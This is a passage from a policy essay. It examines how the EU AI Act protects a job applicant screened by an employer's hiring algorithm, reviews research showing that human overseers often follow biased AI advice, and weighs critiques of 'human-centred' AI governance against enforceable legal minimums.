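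An honest explanation might be that the program ranked her below the cut-off, mainly because of a gap in her employment, and that nobody read her application. If the gap was maternity leave, that would help her bring a discrimination claim under existing equality law. But Article 86 doesn't oblige the employer to reconsider. BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. She would also struggle to prove a pattern, since she can't see how the other 299 applicants fared. She may need help from a public equality body, which could obtain the program's records through the supervising authority.

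Data protection law gives her a stronger right when a significant decision is wholly automated. She can usually contest the decision and demand that a person review it. She may lose that right when a recruiter takes a real part in the decision. Article 86 fills some of the gap because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a program's output. But it applies only where no other European law gives the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that this may limit its practical effect.

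Nobody has to assess the program's effect on her fundamental rights before the supermarket uses it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page limits that duty to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain other systems. The Commission's *Recital 96* page gives banks and insurers as examples of the last group. A city council that used the same program to hire a clerk would have to do the assessment. It could involve representatives of the people affected but wouldn't have to.

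The public gets a register of high-risk systems and an authority that can investigate them. The register would list a hiring program, but private employers don't have to register their own use of it. Nobody has to check what happens when many employers use the same program, so each could pass an inspection while all of them rejected the same qualified applicants.

The Act gives none of them a vote on whether the supermarket should use a program to rank people at all. In some countries, labour law may give a works council a say, but the council represents existing staff, not job applicants.

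### Does mandatory oversight work?

Both the recruiter's duties and much of the applicant's protection depend on a person noticing the program's mistakes. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 of these policies. The evidence suggested that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green also found that the policies make matters worse, because a government can point to the human overseer to justify using a bad algorithm, and blame that person when it fails.

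Later experiments have mostly supported his first point. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published a study of 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The study concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

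Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose among applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with a system that favoured no racial group, people chose applicants from each group at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand made them 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for a job. The participants weren't making real hires and had little reason to distrust the system, though a busy recruiter may not have much more.

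Training alone may not be enough. In a small trial that Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a course on using AI critically. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85%, while those who received wrong advice in half the cases scored about 73%. Part of that gap reflects the benefit of good advice, and the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have scored without any advice, but it does show that trained doctors often failed to make up for bad advice.

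These experiments were short, and an employer that followed the Act conscientiously could give its overseers more help than most participants had. But in a longer record of real work, at the software company described earlier, people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes as AI wrote more of them, even though they could still refuse changes.

Under Article 14, a provider must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness of a bias doesn't remove it, and the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Suppose the hiring program wrongly rejects 50 people out of 1,000. A recruiter who notices and corrects one in five of these mistakes reverses ten rejections. The other 40 people stay rejected, even though she could have overridden the program.

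An employer could measure how often the reviewer catches the program's mistakes by adding applications that the program is known to have misjudged to her pile. If she catches 4 out of 20, the best estimate of her detection rate is 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. If she catches 24 out of 120, the range narrows to about 13–28%, which is precise enough for the employer to conclude that her review isn't protecting many applicants.

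Green proposes requiring evidence of this kind. A public agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then get public approval of its case before using the algorithm. This would move the burden from the person overseeing the algorithm to the institution that gave her that job. The proposal suits a welfare office, but a supermarket doesn't answer to voters, so a regulator would have to judge its evidence instead.

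### The complaint that rights are only a minimum

Better oversight would make the Act work more as its drafters intended, but Sigfrids and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, question whether policy of this kind has the right aim. They wrote before the Act was final, and their three criticisms mainly concern the 2019 guidelines and the national strategies that use the same language.

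One criticism is that policymakers borrowed "human-centred" from product design without adapting it. A designer studies someone in front of a screen, and a government that thinks the same way will treat its citizens as users and overlook the power of technology companies, AI's effect on working life and the physical resources the machines require. Citizens should take part in decisions about what large companies and public services may do with AI.

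Sigfrids and colleagues also object that policy papers mostly reduce human-centredness to respect for fundamental rights. They think these rights are essential but describe only the minimum that human dignity demands. For example, a job applicant can have all her rights respected and still find that no employer will train beginners.

Third, they complain that policy papers use the concept too vaguely for officials to apply it. An organisation can then cite its ethics guidelines and carry on as before, which critics call "ethics washing".

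Sigfrids and colleagues propose that democratic governments combine the perspectives of the user, the community and society, much as Landay proposes for designers. They say governments should involve the people affected and consider indirect and long-term effects. For the hiring program, a labour ministry could hear from recruiters, applicants and unions before the program spread, and ask how it would affect first jobs across the region.

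The complaint about users is only partly true of the finished Act. Articles 14 and 26 rely heavily on the person using the system, but Article 86 gives a right to someone who may never have seen it. The complaint about rights fits better, because the hiring case showed almost no help for people harmed by the combined effect of many lawful decisions. But the proposal has the same weakness as the policy papers. Sigfrids and colleagues name mutual trust and communication among its prerequisites, and an inspector can't easily establish whether a ministry has achieved either. The three perspectives may also conflict, and the ministry would then have to choose between them.

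### The case for enforceable minimums

The OECD's AI principles cover inclusive growth, well-being, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. A 2024 update added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. The principles are a recommendation, so governments that endorse them make a political commitment that people can't enforce in court.

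The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The treaty can bind the states that ratify it once five have done so, including at least three Council members. But its duties fall on states, which have some choice in how they deal with private companies, and it exempts activities that protect national security. The supermarket's applicant would therefore depend on what her own government did to carry it out.

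The AI Act is narrower than either text, and its defenders can argue that this is its strength. "Promote well-being" is too vague for anyone to show that the supermarket has failed to do it, whereas a duty to tell applicants that it uses this program is specific enough to check. Such a duty also protects conscientious employers, because their competitors have to bear the same cost. And it avoids Ryan's objection to much of human-centred AI, which is that it needs agreement about what a good human life contains. People who disagree about that can still agree that an employer shouldn't reject a woman for having taken maternity leave. The "ethics washing" that Sigfrids and colleagues describe is also evidence that broad aims achieve little when nobody can enforce them.

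This argument is persuasive where a harm has an identifiable victim, though the Act sometimes falls short of it. A deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For the impact assessment and the right to an explanation, the Act sets no such maximum and leaves penalties to each member state. The delay also means most of the legal minimum protects nobody for 16 months. Meanwhile, a company may treat that minimum as all anyone can expect of it.

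The argument is weaker for harms spread across a population, because no single applicant can show that a wider pattern denied her a chance. A legislator could also turn part of that broader aim into a duty, for example by requiring any provider whose program screens more than a tenth of a country's job applications to publish how often the program rejects the same people everywhere they apply. An inspector could check the figure, and the public could debate whether it was acceptable.
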